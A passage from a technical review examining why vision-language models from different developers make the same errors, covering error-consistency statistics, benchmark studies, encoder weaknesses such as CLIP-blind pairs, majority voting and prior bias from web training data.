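| Model A right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They match on 50 + 30 items, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and κ is 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. If the models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 16 items and κ would be zero. If they failed on exactly the same 40 items, κ would be 1.

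Two models can have a high κ just because some items are harder than others for models in general. Suppose 50 of the 100 items are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has an independent 20% chance of success on each of the other 50. Each model is still 60% accurate overall. On average they match on 84 items, which gives a κ of 0.67. This is higher than in the first example, even though one model's success on a hard item doesn't help predict the other's.

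Error consistency also ignores what the wrong answers were. If one model counts five circles and another counts nine when there are seven, κ treats them as agreeing. To detect shared errors, researchers can take only the items that both models got wrong and measure how often the two wrong answers match. With $k$ options and one correct answer, two models that choose at random among the wrong options will match with probability

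$$
\frac{1}{k-1}
$$

This probability is one third for four options and one ninth for ten. In the example above, if the 30 items that both models missed had four options each, chance alone would produce about 10 matching answers, so 25 would point to a shared error.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always match, and the measure is useless. For open-ended counting, the rate of matches expected by chance isn't fixed. If two models tend to be off by one, each will usually answer 6 or 8 when the count is 7, and half of their joint errors could match by chance.

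### Evidence from text tasks

The largest study of matching wrong answers concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 questions.

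On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Chance agreement was lower there because most questions had ten options, and Kim and colleagues averaged it across questions with different numbers of options. Every pair on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

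The researchers then used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most on their errors. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company adds only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, and sharing an architecture adds 8.

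More accurate models may be converging because they learn from similar data. They may also get fewer easy questions wrong, so that their remaining errors fall on questions with one especially tempting wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both choose the correct answer and both be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and better models may choose them more often.

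In the study's third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors relative to human ratings were also correlated. These results make shared errors in VLMs more plausible, since a VLM contains a language model that may already favour the same answers as its competitors. But because the tasks used only text, the results can't show whether VLMs misread an image in the same way.

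### Overlap among open vision-language models

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 open VLMs from eight families, including Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Molmo, on three benchmarks. VQAv2 contains questions about photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in images, and GQA combines several objects and relations in a question.

Bugaud correlated the models' scores question by question. If two models are equally accurate and their answers are marked right or wrong, this correlation equals κ.

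| Benchmark | Questions | Correlation within families | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 20,001 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| GQA | 12,578 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Bugaud emphasises the higher correlation within families, but some of those models are almost identical. Three of the five Qwen2.5-VL models are fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the two Molmo entries differ only in their prompts. Given this overlap, the correlation between different developers' models is surprisingly high, at only about a fifth below the correlation within families.

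Part of the remaining correlation must come from the questions themselves. VQAv2 and TextVQA grade each answer against the answers of ten people, so every model is likely to lose marks on questions where those people disagreed. Ordinary differences in difficulty can also produce correlations this large, as the example with easy and hard items showed. The result is therefore strong evidence that models from different families fail on the same questions, but much weaker evidence that they fail for the same reason.

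### Do the models ignore the same images?

Zhang's *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, from September 2026, examines how much a model's answer depends on the part of the image the question asks about. For each question, a parser picks out the main noun phrase, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?" An object detector then finds a box around the spoon, and another network turns the box into an outline. Zhang blurs the outlined region and runs the model on both the original and the blurred image.

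The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) compares the probabilities that the model gives to the next token in the two cases:

$$
\mathrm{VSI} = \sum_t f(t \mid x,q)\,\log\frac{f(t \mid x,q)}{f(t \mid x_\sigma,q)}
$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_\sigma$ the blurred one, $q$ the question and $t$ a possible next token. The index is zero if the blur doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the difference between them increases.

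Zhang tested six open models (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Idefics3, Qwen3-VL-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL) on three perception benchmarks. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, MMVP tests visual details in images that CLIP tends to confuse, and HallusionBench includes illusions and charts. The blur hardly affected the output (a VSI below 0.05) on between 40% and 97% of the items, depending on the model and benchmark.

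To see whether the same items were insensitive for different models, Zhang ranked the items by VSI for each model and correlated the rankings. The mean rank correlation over the 15 pairs of models was 0.40, with a mean of 0.51 for pairs within a family and 0.37 across families. Shuffling the items in four of the pairs showed that agreement this strong would very rarely arise by chance.

Zhang also trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. On 83 images with low sensitivity, the probes were right 72–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the models' top answer changed for only 2–11% of these images. On images with high sensitivity, the probes were right 86–91% of the time and the answers changed more often. Zhang concludes that the encoder captures the blur but this information doesn't reach the output.

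The probe result is weaker evidence than the reported gap of 0.66–0.71 suggests. Zhang calculates this gap by subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy. A probe that guessed at random would still score 0.50, so the gap would be about 0.4 or more even if the encoder hadn't detected the blur. Detecting that a region is blurry is also different from identifying what is in it. The encoder could detect the loss of sharpness, which the model doesn't need to mention to answer a question about a spoon.

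### Shared pretraining, or questions that don't need the region

Zhang infers from the agreement across families that contrastive pretraining shapes which images the models ignore, arguing that the families have no other component in common. The encoders are more closely related than Zhang assumes, since Qwen3-VL's began as SigLIP 2, a successor to the one in Idefics3. The larger problem is that all six models have contrastively pretrained encoders, so comparing them can't show whether contrastive pretraining makes a difference. The agreement could also come from the web data and late fusion that the models share, or from the questions, which were the same for all of them.

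Some of those questions may be answerable without the blurred region. If a photograph shows a table laid with forks and bowls, a model can guess that there is a spoon. The blur would then not affect any capable model's answer to that question, whatever its encoder, and the rankings would correlate across model families.

If this explanation is correct, models should mostly be right on the items where the blur has little effect. Zhang's error rates support this. In the least sensitive fifth of the items, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of POPE questions and 15.0% of MMVP questions wrong. In the most sensitive fifth, it got 25.0% of MMVP questions wrong. The percentages suggest that each fifth held only about 20 questions, but the results for all six models support the same conclusion. On MMVP, errors were about as common among the least sensitive items as among the most sensitive.

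Some of POPE's questions are about objects that aren't in the picture, so they have no relevant region to blur. The detector still found a box for more than 97% of all the questions, so for many absent objects the blur must have landed on something else. A model that still answers "no" to these questions after the blur is correct.

The correlation across families was lower on MMVP (0.29) than on POPE (0.54), where the rest of the scene often reveals the answer. This also suggests that CLIP-style contrastive pretraining is not the main cause. If it were, one might expect the families to agree most on MMVP, whose images were chosen because CLIP confuses them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

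The alternative can't explain everything. When Zhang blurred the whole image, Qwen3-VL stayed insensitive on only 6% of a sample of items, so most questions needed something from the picture, even if the blurred region wasn't essential. On POPE, the least sensitive items had about 1.7 times as many errors as the most sensitive, averaged over the six models. Zhang also found that two Qwen models and LLaVA-1.5 were all insensitive, confident and wrong on 11 of roughly a thousand items. But these were yes-or-no questions, so models that were wrong had to give the same wrong answer, and the 11 items add little evidence of a shared error.

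A cleaner test would remove every question that the models can answer from the blurred image alone, then recalculate the correlation. Until someone does this, a correlation of 0.37 across families shows that, for many models, some questions depend less than others on the blurred region, but not that the models' pretraining is the reason.

### Commercial models on the same images

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, February 2026) found clear differences between commercial model families. The study gave Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking 15 grids, each with 15 rows and 15 columns, and the models had to copy out which cells were filled. One version of each image used a hash sign for a filled cell and a dot for an empty one. The other showed the filled cells as black squares on white, without grid lines.

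Levental scored the models with F1, which combines the share of filled cells that a model found with the share of the cells it marked that were actually filled. The last column of the table is calculated from the two shares that Levental reports.

| Model | F1 with symbols (%) | F1 with squares (%) | Cells marked for every 100 filled squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 75 |
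| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 112 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 | 39 |

All three did far worse on the squares, so they share a difficulty, but their wrong answers differed. Claude under-counted, marking 45 cells on average when 60 were filled, and put many of them in the wrong place. ChatGPT over-counted on the dense grids, marking 112–133 cells when 78–94 were filled, as if it had blurred and expanded the true clusters. Gemini did best on the sparse grids, but on the denser ones it repeated the same L-shaped pattern whatever the image showed.

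Claude roughly followed the picture and Gemini did not, but counting the marked cells alone would have hidden this difference. Both models would appear to under-count, since Gemini marked even fewer cells overall than Claude.

Levental ran each condition once, apart from a second Gemini run that did worse, and used web interfaces that may resize images. With so few runs, the exact scores could easily change. The different kinds of failure are harder to attribute to chance, because Gemini repeated its template across all the dense grids.

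Levental argues that the different failures of three independent models point to a structural limit common to current VLMs. This is possible, since each model might lose the positions of the squares at a similar stage and then fill in the missing detail differently. But the failures could equally have different causes, and the encoders of all three models are undisclosed.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) is a larger comparison of how commercial models read eye charts on which a letter E faces left, right, up or down. It tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their consumer apps, each in a fast mode and a thinking mode, and collected 50,420 judgements of individual letters.

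On a chart where every E pointed up, Claude and Gemini both scored zero in fast mode. Measured by error consistency, they would agree perfectly on this chart, but Claude mostly read the letters as pointing down, while most of Gemini's errors across all the charts were reading letters as pointing right. GPT read the same chart with 96.6% accuracy, so at least one current VLM can do the task.

Two of the models favored the same wrong answer. In fast mode, Grok answered "right" in 73% of its errors and Gemini in 59%. A printed E normally faces right, so these models may have defaulted to that direction when they couldn't tell which way the letter faced. Claude's wrong answers were mainly "down", and GPT's were mainly "up" in thinking mode.

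Wasif and colleagues report that all four models gave the same direction for 31.8% of the letters in fast mode and 43.8% in thinking mode. Their κ values for the two modes, 0.37 and 0.53, measure agreement on the direction chosen, so they are not error consistency. Both the percentages and the κ values include correct answers, and the researchers don't report how often two models gave the same wrong direction for the same letter. On most charts every letter faces the same way, so the thousands of judgements amount to far fewer independent tests.

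The failure on the upward chart also depended on how the researchers accessed Claude. It read that chart perfectly in an earlier test through the API, but almost never did so in the app's fast mode. The app may process images differently or use another version of the model. Either way, it would be wrong to treat Claude's confusion of up and down as a fixed property of its encoder.

Together, the two studies suggest that commercial models share errors mainly when the image suggests a familiar answer. The three models produced three kinds of wrong grid when the grid was arbitrary and had no familiar answer. Two of the four models were biased towards the usual direction of a letter E. The bias is even stronger for familiar animals and logos, where a 75.70% bias rate on altered images is the clearest shared error. When there is no obvious familiar answer, models can differ even in whether they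 fail. For example, Gemini followed curves in BabyVision on which Claude scored zero.

### What overlap does to a vote

Someone who doesn't trust one model might ask GPT, Gemini and Claude the same question and take the majority answer. Whether this helps depends on the overlap in their errors. If each model is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

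$$
0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648
$$

The vote reaches 64.8%, a gain of 4.8 points. If all three models always make the same errors, the vote stays at 60%.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *Diversity Matters* (2026) uses a simple model in which, with probability $\lambda$, every model except the best gives the same answer, and otherwise the models answer independently. With three models, two matching answers already form a majority, so the vote's accuracy is

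$$
A(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)A_0 + \lambda c
$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy with independent answers and $c$ is the accuracy of the shared answer. If both the shared answer and each model's own answers are right 60% of the time, κ between the two copying models equals $\lambda$. At the κ of 0.58 from the earlier example, the vote reaches 62.0%, and more than half of the gain has gone.

Voting can also lower accuracy when one model is better than the others. Suppose the best of three models is 80% accurate and the other two are 60% accurate. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is 74.4% accurate, which is worse than the best model alone. If the two weaker models always agree, they decide every vote and accuracy falls to 60%.

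Bugaud estimates that the 17 open models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters because their errors overlap. A simple majority vote beat the best single model on TextVQA, by 85.7% to 82.9%, but scored about the same on VQAv2 and slightly worse on GQA. The models' errors were least correlated on TextVQA and most correlated on GQA.

The best model was right and the weighted vote was wrong on 1.5–6.5% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Bugaud tried having each model family agree on one answer before the families voted. This method answered 18–26% of those questions correctly, but it missed some that the ordinary vote had got right.

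The loss from voting can be larger on text. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

A model used to check another can miss the mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

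The worst case for a user is therefore a familiar-looking image that has been changed, because models from several companies may agree on the same wrong answer. On images like Levental's grids, the models' answers would differ so much that the user could at least tell something was wrong.

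## The case for a shared weakness in vision encoders

GPT, Gemini, Claude and the open models may fail on the same images because of their vision encoders, which run before the rest of the model. Contrastive pretraining does little to train an encoder to separate photographs that would get the same caption, such as one of a dog facing left and one of a dog facing right. The encoder may then map both to nearly the same vector.

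Write $E(x)$ for the encoder's output on image $x$, and $f$ for the rest of the model. The answer to a question $q$ is then

$$
a = f(E(x), q)
$$

If an encoder $E$ produces the same output for two different images, so that $E(x_1) = E(x_2)$, the model can't tell them apart and can't reliably answer any question whose answer differs between them. A larger language model wouldn't help, because it never receives the pixels. Every VLM built on that encoder would have the same problem, and most open VLMs use encoders from a few related families.

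The argument is conclusive only if the two outputs are equal. If they are merely close, later layers could still detect the difference. So the case depends on how often encoders produce similar outputs for visibly different images, and on whether VLMs fail on those images.

### Pairs of images that CLIP barely separates

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for such images. They encoded the images with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They kept pairs whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose DINOv2 vectors had a similarity below 0.6, and called them "CLIP-blind" pairs.

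They then inspected the pairs by hand, found the detail that CLIP had overlooked in each, and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model sees one image at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing between two options would score 25%.

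Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V, tested in late 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right. GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, but Google's older Bard and the open models did not. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% and the original LLaVA 5.5%.

Scores far below 25% fit the encoder explanation well. A model that can't distinguish two images gives the same answer for both, so it gets only one question in each pair right and scores zero. The original LLaVA scored close to zero.

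To check whether the wording was to blame, Tong and colleagues tried swapping the two options and relabelling them. GPT-4V scored 40.3% with the options swapped and 37.3% with them relabelled. They concluded that the fault lay in the vision encoder rather than the language model. The test does rule out a habit of picking the first option, but a language model that received the visual detail and ignored it could have produced the same scores.

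A similarity of 0.95 also leaves an angle of about 18° between two vectors, which is enough to encode a difference. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* predicts how well 70 encoders will work in VLMs by checking whether images that an encoder places close together have captions that the language model also places close together. With one vector per image, the predicted ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with the real one. Rescaling the vectors so that a few directions no longer dominated the rest raised the correlation to 0.78. Comparing images patch by patch, without the rescaling, raised it to 0.55. Two images can evidently be close by CLIP's overall measure and still differ in ways that a VLM can use.

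### Do VLMs fail where CLIP fails?

Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the MMVP questions by the kind of detail involved, which produced nine patterns: orientation, the presence of a feature, state (such as whether the ground is wet), quantity, position, colour, physical structure, text and viewpoint.

They then tested ten CLIP-style encoders without a language model attached. Each encoder had to match two images to two short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each visual pattern. The original CLIP matched 19% of the pairs, and the best encoder, a DFN model with nearly a billion parameters, matched 39%. An EVA-02 model with five billion parameters matched only 33%. Bigger networks and more data helped with colour and state, but no encoder matched more than 27% of the orientation pairs.

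Across the nine patterns, the correlation between each VLM's accuracy and CLIP's was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-style encoders. It was 0.79 for Bard, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-4V.

Tong and colleagues interpret the high values as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over into the VLMs, including some closed ones. But each correlation is based on only nine data points. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and the interval for GPT-4V's runs from moderately negative to strongly positive. Some patterns may also be harder for any vision system. A question about colour is probably easier than one about viewpoint, and that difference in difficulty alone would produce a positive correlation. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed VLMs with encoders that weren't trained on captions.

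### Where MMVP stands in 2026

MMVP is no longer a hard test for leading models. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) lists scores of 77.66% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 80.00% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 84.67% for GPT-4o and 86.33% for GPT-5. These are probably percentages of single questions rather than pairs, since 86.33% matches 259 of 300 questions but no whole number of the 150 pairs. If so, GPT-5 missed 41 questions and got both questions right in between 73% and 86% of pairs. Even the low end of that range is about twice GPT-4V's score.

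Qwen3-VL's encoder is a further-trained SigLIP 2, so a VLM whose encoder was pretrained contrastively won't necessarily fail on CLIP-blind pairs, at least if the developer keeps training the encoder.

In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), Zhang, Tao and colleagues described MMVP as largely saturated. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, includes tracing a rope through its crossings and counting the separate regions in an aerial view. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, answered 10.6% of the 85 items correctly, while three people averaged 96.1%. If models can now answer most MMVP questions, such as which way a dog is facing, but still fail at these tasks, the confusions MMVP collected can't be the main reason for the remaining failures. The encoder might still lose other details, such as very small gaps.

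### A gap smaller than a patch

LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 × 14. That gives 24 patches in each direction and 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. Suppose the image contains two circles, each 48 pixels across, with a gap between them of 5% of their diameter, one of the sizes in BlindTest. The gap is then

$$
0.05 \times 48 = 2.4 \text{ pixels}
$$

The gap is about a sixth of a patch's width. For it to be as wide as a patch, each circle would have to be 280 pixels across, and two circles of that size wouldn't fit side by side in the image. So whether the circles touch always depends on detail inside single patches or in a thin strip across the border between two patches.

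This makes the task hard for the encoder but not impossible. A 14 × 14 patch in three colours contains 588 numbers, and the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 represents each patch with 1,024 numbers, so the first step does not have to discard the gap.

There is only weak evidence that sharper images help, as they should if patch size were the main problem. Tong and colleagues raised the original LLaVA's resolution from 224 to 336 pixels, which more than doubled the number of visual tokens, and its MMVP score went from 5.5% to 6.0%. When they tested encoders alone, higher-resolution versions did no better on average, and the DFN encoder dropped from 39% to 35%. But most MMVP questions concern details much larger than a few pixels, so they are a poor test of tiny gaps. In BlindTest, images three times as wide barely changed the scores on touching circles. That is better evidence against patch size as the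 main problem, provided the models didn't shrink the images before encoding them.

### Combining and replacing encoders

Changing the encoder while keeping the rest of the model fixed is a more direct test. Tong and colleagues did this first by blending CLIP's features with DINOv2's in the original LLaVA. With 75% DINOv2, the MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. With DINOv2 alone, MMVP fell back to 13.4%. Tong and colleagues had selected the MMVP pairs to be ones that DINOv2 separates, yet the VLM built on it did worse than guessing. Evidently, an encoder that registers the difference is not enough if the language model can't use its output.

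Interleaving the tokens from the two encoders worked better, raising the MMVP score to 16.7% without hurting instruction following. The extra tokens don't explain the gain, because the higher-resolution LLaVA used even more tokens and scored 6.0%.

*BRAVE* (Kar, Tonioni and colleagues, 2024) compared eight encoders in otherwise identical VLMs. Five had learned from captions, either directly or by imitating CLIP, two had learned by classifying images, and one, DINOv2, had learned from images alone.

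| Encoder | Training | MMVP pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | captions | 15.3 |
| OpenCLIP-G | captions | 22.0 |
| SigLIP-G/14 | captions | 24.0 |
| SILC-G/16 | captions and images alone | 24.0 |
| EVA-CLIP-g | imitating CLIP's features | 27.3 |
| ViT-G | classification | 20.7 |
| ViT-e | classification | 25.3 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | images alone | 22.0 |

CLIP-L/14 came last, as expected, since the benchmark was made from images that it confuses. But the three encoders trained without captions did no better than the other caption-trained encoders, so this comparison is no evidence that training on captions causes the weakness.

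The low scores may be partly due to how Kar and colleagues connected the encoders to the language model. A small network compressed each encoder's output into 32 vectors before the language model received it. For CLIP, the compressed output had less than a tenth as many numbers as the original, so fine detail could have been lost at this step even if the encoder had captured it.

Kar and colleagues then combined five of the encoders in one model, which scored 42.0% on MMVP, well above the best single encoder. The gains elsewhere were much smaller. At the same image resolution, the combined model beat the best single encoder by 2.6 points on VQAv2, 1.6 on OK-VQA (which requires outside knowledge), and 1.4 on GQA. The combined model also had 160 vectors per image instead of 32, and extra training at higher resolution before the MMVP test, so its 42.0% can't be attributed to the variety of encoders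 alone.

Most studies that compare CLIP with DINO or its successor, DINOv2, use encoders trained on different amounts of data. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP and a DINO encoder with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. They then repeated the search for divergent pairs, looking both for images that only CLIP placed close together and for images that only DINO did. CLIP placed images close together when they showed the same type of object or the same text. DINO did so when they shared colours and style, and it was less sensitive than CLIP to changes in orientation. DINO therefore has blind pairs of its own, and a benchmark made from those would make CLIP look better.

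Other researchers have kept CLIP and tried to repair it. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes the encoder to capture more visual detail, and *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) trains it on edited images and longer captions. *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025) leaves the encoder in place and adds a self-supervised visual objective to LLaVA's training. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) instead replaces CLIP with a newer encoder, RICE-ViT.

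| Change | What improved | What stayed level or got worse |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 tokens added to LLaVA-1.5 (Tong and colleagues) | MMVP, 24.7% to 31.3% | Text in images, 61.3% to 58.7% |
| DINO instead of CLIP, same data (Liu and colleagues) | Some vision-centred tasks, slightly | Text in images, 47.5% to 40.0%; most other tasks level |
| CLIP fine-tuned for detail (*un²CLIP*) | MMVP, to 31.3%, and other vision-centred tests | General benchmarks gained less |
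| Self-supervised objective added (*Seeing Beyond Words*) | Vision-centred tests, by 0.8 and 1.4 points | Text in images, down about half a point |
| RICE-ViT instead of CLIP (*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*) | Infographics by 6.3 points, text reading by 5.0 | None; all benchmarks rose |

The choice of encoder clearly matters, but mostly for reading text. Changing it moves vision-centred scores by a few points, and no change brings MMVP scores close to the human level. These studies mainly use photographs, documents and charts, so they can't show whether another encoder would help a model count line crossings.

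Developers also choose encoders partly by how well they read text. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025), for example, compares CLIP, DFN and SigLIP and adopts SigLIP because it did best, especially on fine-grained tasks involving text. If many teams select encoders this way, they may end up with similar ones without testing whether those encoders capture crossings or small gaps.

### Encoders without contrastive pretraining

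Training a good encoder may not require captions. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter encoder on web images without captions. It matched SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on visual question answering, though it did worse than SigLIP at a resolution of 384 pixels. If contrastive training with captions were a severe handicap, this encoder should have outperformed both.

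Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, tested this more thoroughly. They trained whole VLMs from scratch, some with an encoder they had pretrained and others with a randomly initialized encoder that learned alongside the language model. With total computation held equal, the randomly initialized encoders did as well as those pretrained with contrastive matching, image-only training or captioning.

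Two other results from Brown and colleagues fit the encoder explanation better. Longer contrastive pretraining raised the encoder's object recognition accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, but did not improve the finished VLM's answers to questions about images. When they added vision to a language model already trained on text, as developers do for most open VLMs, the contrastive encoder did worse than the one trained from scratch, especially on text, charts and vision-centred questions. The researchers suggest that contrastive features miss fine detail and that a language model already trained on text cannot easily reshape them.

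This is probably the best recent evidence for a weakness specific to contrastive encoders, but it comes from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The encoder trained from scratch also learned from captions, which were detailed and written by another VLM. The comparison therefore tests the contrastive method, but not whether learning from captions in general does harm.

Some current models could be used to test directly whether contrastive pretraining causes the shared failures. According to Brown and colleagues, Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch with the rest of the model, while Gemma 4 and Inkling have no separate encoder. If these models failed on BlindTest in the same way as models built on SigLIP, contrastive pretraining would probably not be the common cause.

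### Pictures that appear when the image shrinks

Encoders can also fail when shapes are too large, rather than too small. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) generated 112 scenes, such as a city street or a mountain lake, whose light and dark areas also form a word or an object. People can find the hidden content by stepping back or squinting.

Li and colleagues asked 11 VLMs, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, what each image contained and whether anything was hidden in it. None recognised more than 5.4% of the hidden words or objects, and most recognised none. Even when the question named the hidden content, no model scored above 11%. Li and colleagues then shrank the images from 512 to 1,440 pixels on a side to between 32 and 128 pixels, and every model recognised between 91% and 100% of the hidden content.

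Models from different developers all failed to read the hidden word in the full-size image, and shrinking the image fixed the problem for all of them. Shrinking only removes information, so the word was already present in the full-size image. The models must therefore have been able to recognise it, but the fine texture of the scene interfered.

A large image produces many nearly identical visual tokens, and Li and colleagues argue that these draw attention away from the hidden shape. This can't be the full explanation for LLaVA-1.5, which resizes every image to 336 pixels and so always produces 576 tokens. For that model, shrinking a picture to 64 pixels and enlarging it again works as a blur. The blur probably helps by removing texture, which leaves the large shape as the most prominent thing in the picture. But Li and colleagues also tried to imitate squinting by changing brightness and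 contrast or tracing edges, and this hardly ever worked.

That shrinking the image helps also shows that "weak encoders" may cover several different problems. Shrinking would make a 2.4-pixel gap between two circles even harder to detect, while a sharper image would bring back the texture that hides the word. The experiment also doesn't prove that the encoder is at fault. It tests only how changing the input affects the answer, so the encoder might have captured the large shape at full size without the language model using it.

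### The same encoder with different results

Comparing two versions of LLaVA suggests that much of the trouble can arise after the encoder. In tests by Tong and colleagues, the original LLaVA scored 6.0% on MMVP and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, although both used CLIP at 336 pixels, with 576 tokens. The newer version had more varied training data and a newer language model, so most of what the first version missed must have been present in CLIP's output. Linear probes also support this. In Zhang's *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, they could often detect a blur that left the model's answer unchanged.

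The explanation remains an inference for the commercial models because their encoders are undisclosed. The most direct evidence for it in those models is still the correlations from 2023.

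## The case for shared web training data

Even a VLM with a perfect encoder could miscount the legs of a five-legged dog, because the rest of the model has learned that dogs have four. GPT, Gemini, Claude and the open models all learned from web text and images, where dogs almost always have four legs, so they would all learn the same expectation. If they all rely on it when an image shows something else, they will give the same wrong answer, whatever encoders they use.

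Relying on expectations is sensible for ordinary pictures. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal observer would weigh the image against them:

$$
\frac{P(5 \mid \text{image})}{P(4 \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid 5)}{P(\text{image} \mid 4)} \times \frac{P(5)}{P(4)}
$$

The left side is the odds that the dog has five legs rather than four. On the right, the first fraction is how much better the image fits five legs than four, and the second is how common five-legged dogs are relative to four-legged ones. If the image fits five legs a thousand times better but only one dog in a million has five, the odds still favour four by a thousand to one. In a normal photograph, four would almost always be right, since a tail or a shadow can look like an extra leg.

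A VLM doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, but training on ordinary images rewards answers that follow them. A poor view of the legs brings the first fraction closer to 1, so expectations should affect the answer most when the model's view is least clear.

If this explanation is right, models from different companies should give the same wrong answer about a familiar subject, and they should give it less often when the subject is hard to recognise. They should also do better on images that have no usual answer.

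### Five-legged animals and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* with counterfactual images, which show familiar subjects altered so that the usual answer is wrong. Their benchmark, VLMBias, covers seven subjects. For the animals, they had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known species and Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and then add a leg. After checking the images by hand, they kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also used image generators for the logos, and drew the other five subjects with code.

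Earlier tests often put the false assumption into the question, for example by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture showed the opposite. Vo and colleagues used neutral wording, so a wrong answer couldn't come from a misleading question. They asked "How many legs does this animal have?" and called the Nike swoosh a stylized curve.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last three all come from OpenAI.

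| Subject | What the researchers changed | Mean accuracy (%) | Range over the five models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12 | 0–9.52 |
| Car and shoe logos | A stripe, circle, curve or similar part | 6.13 | 1.96–9.31 |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 | 2.50–14.58 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 8.68–44.10 |
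| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 | 0–4.76 |
| Optical illusions | Answer reversed in half of the images | 50.87 | 48.61–54.29 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 17.56–34.52 |

The mean over the seven subjects is 17.05%. This slightly overstates the models' performance, because the illusion score includes the original illusions as well as the altered ones. With only the altered illusions, the mean would be about 13%.

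All five models scored 100% on 66 unaltered images, which covered every subject except the newly invented grids. They identified each animal, logo, flag and board and gave the usual count. For the illusions, they only had to name the figure and state the standard question and its answer.

On the altered images, 75.70% of the answers matched the expected, wrong one, a share the researchers call the bias rate. It was 76.79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 76.63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.62% for GPT-4.1, 74.81% for o3 and 73.66% for o4-mini. With rates this high, any two of the five models must have given the same expected answer to at least 48% of the questions, averaged over the subjects. BabyVision's scores alone couldn't show that the models give the same wrong answers.

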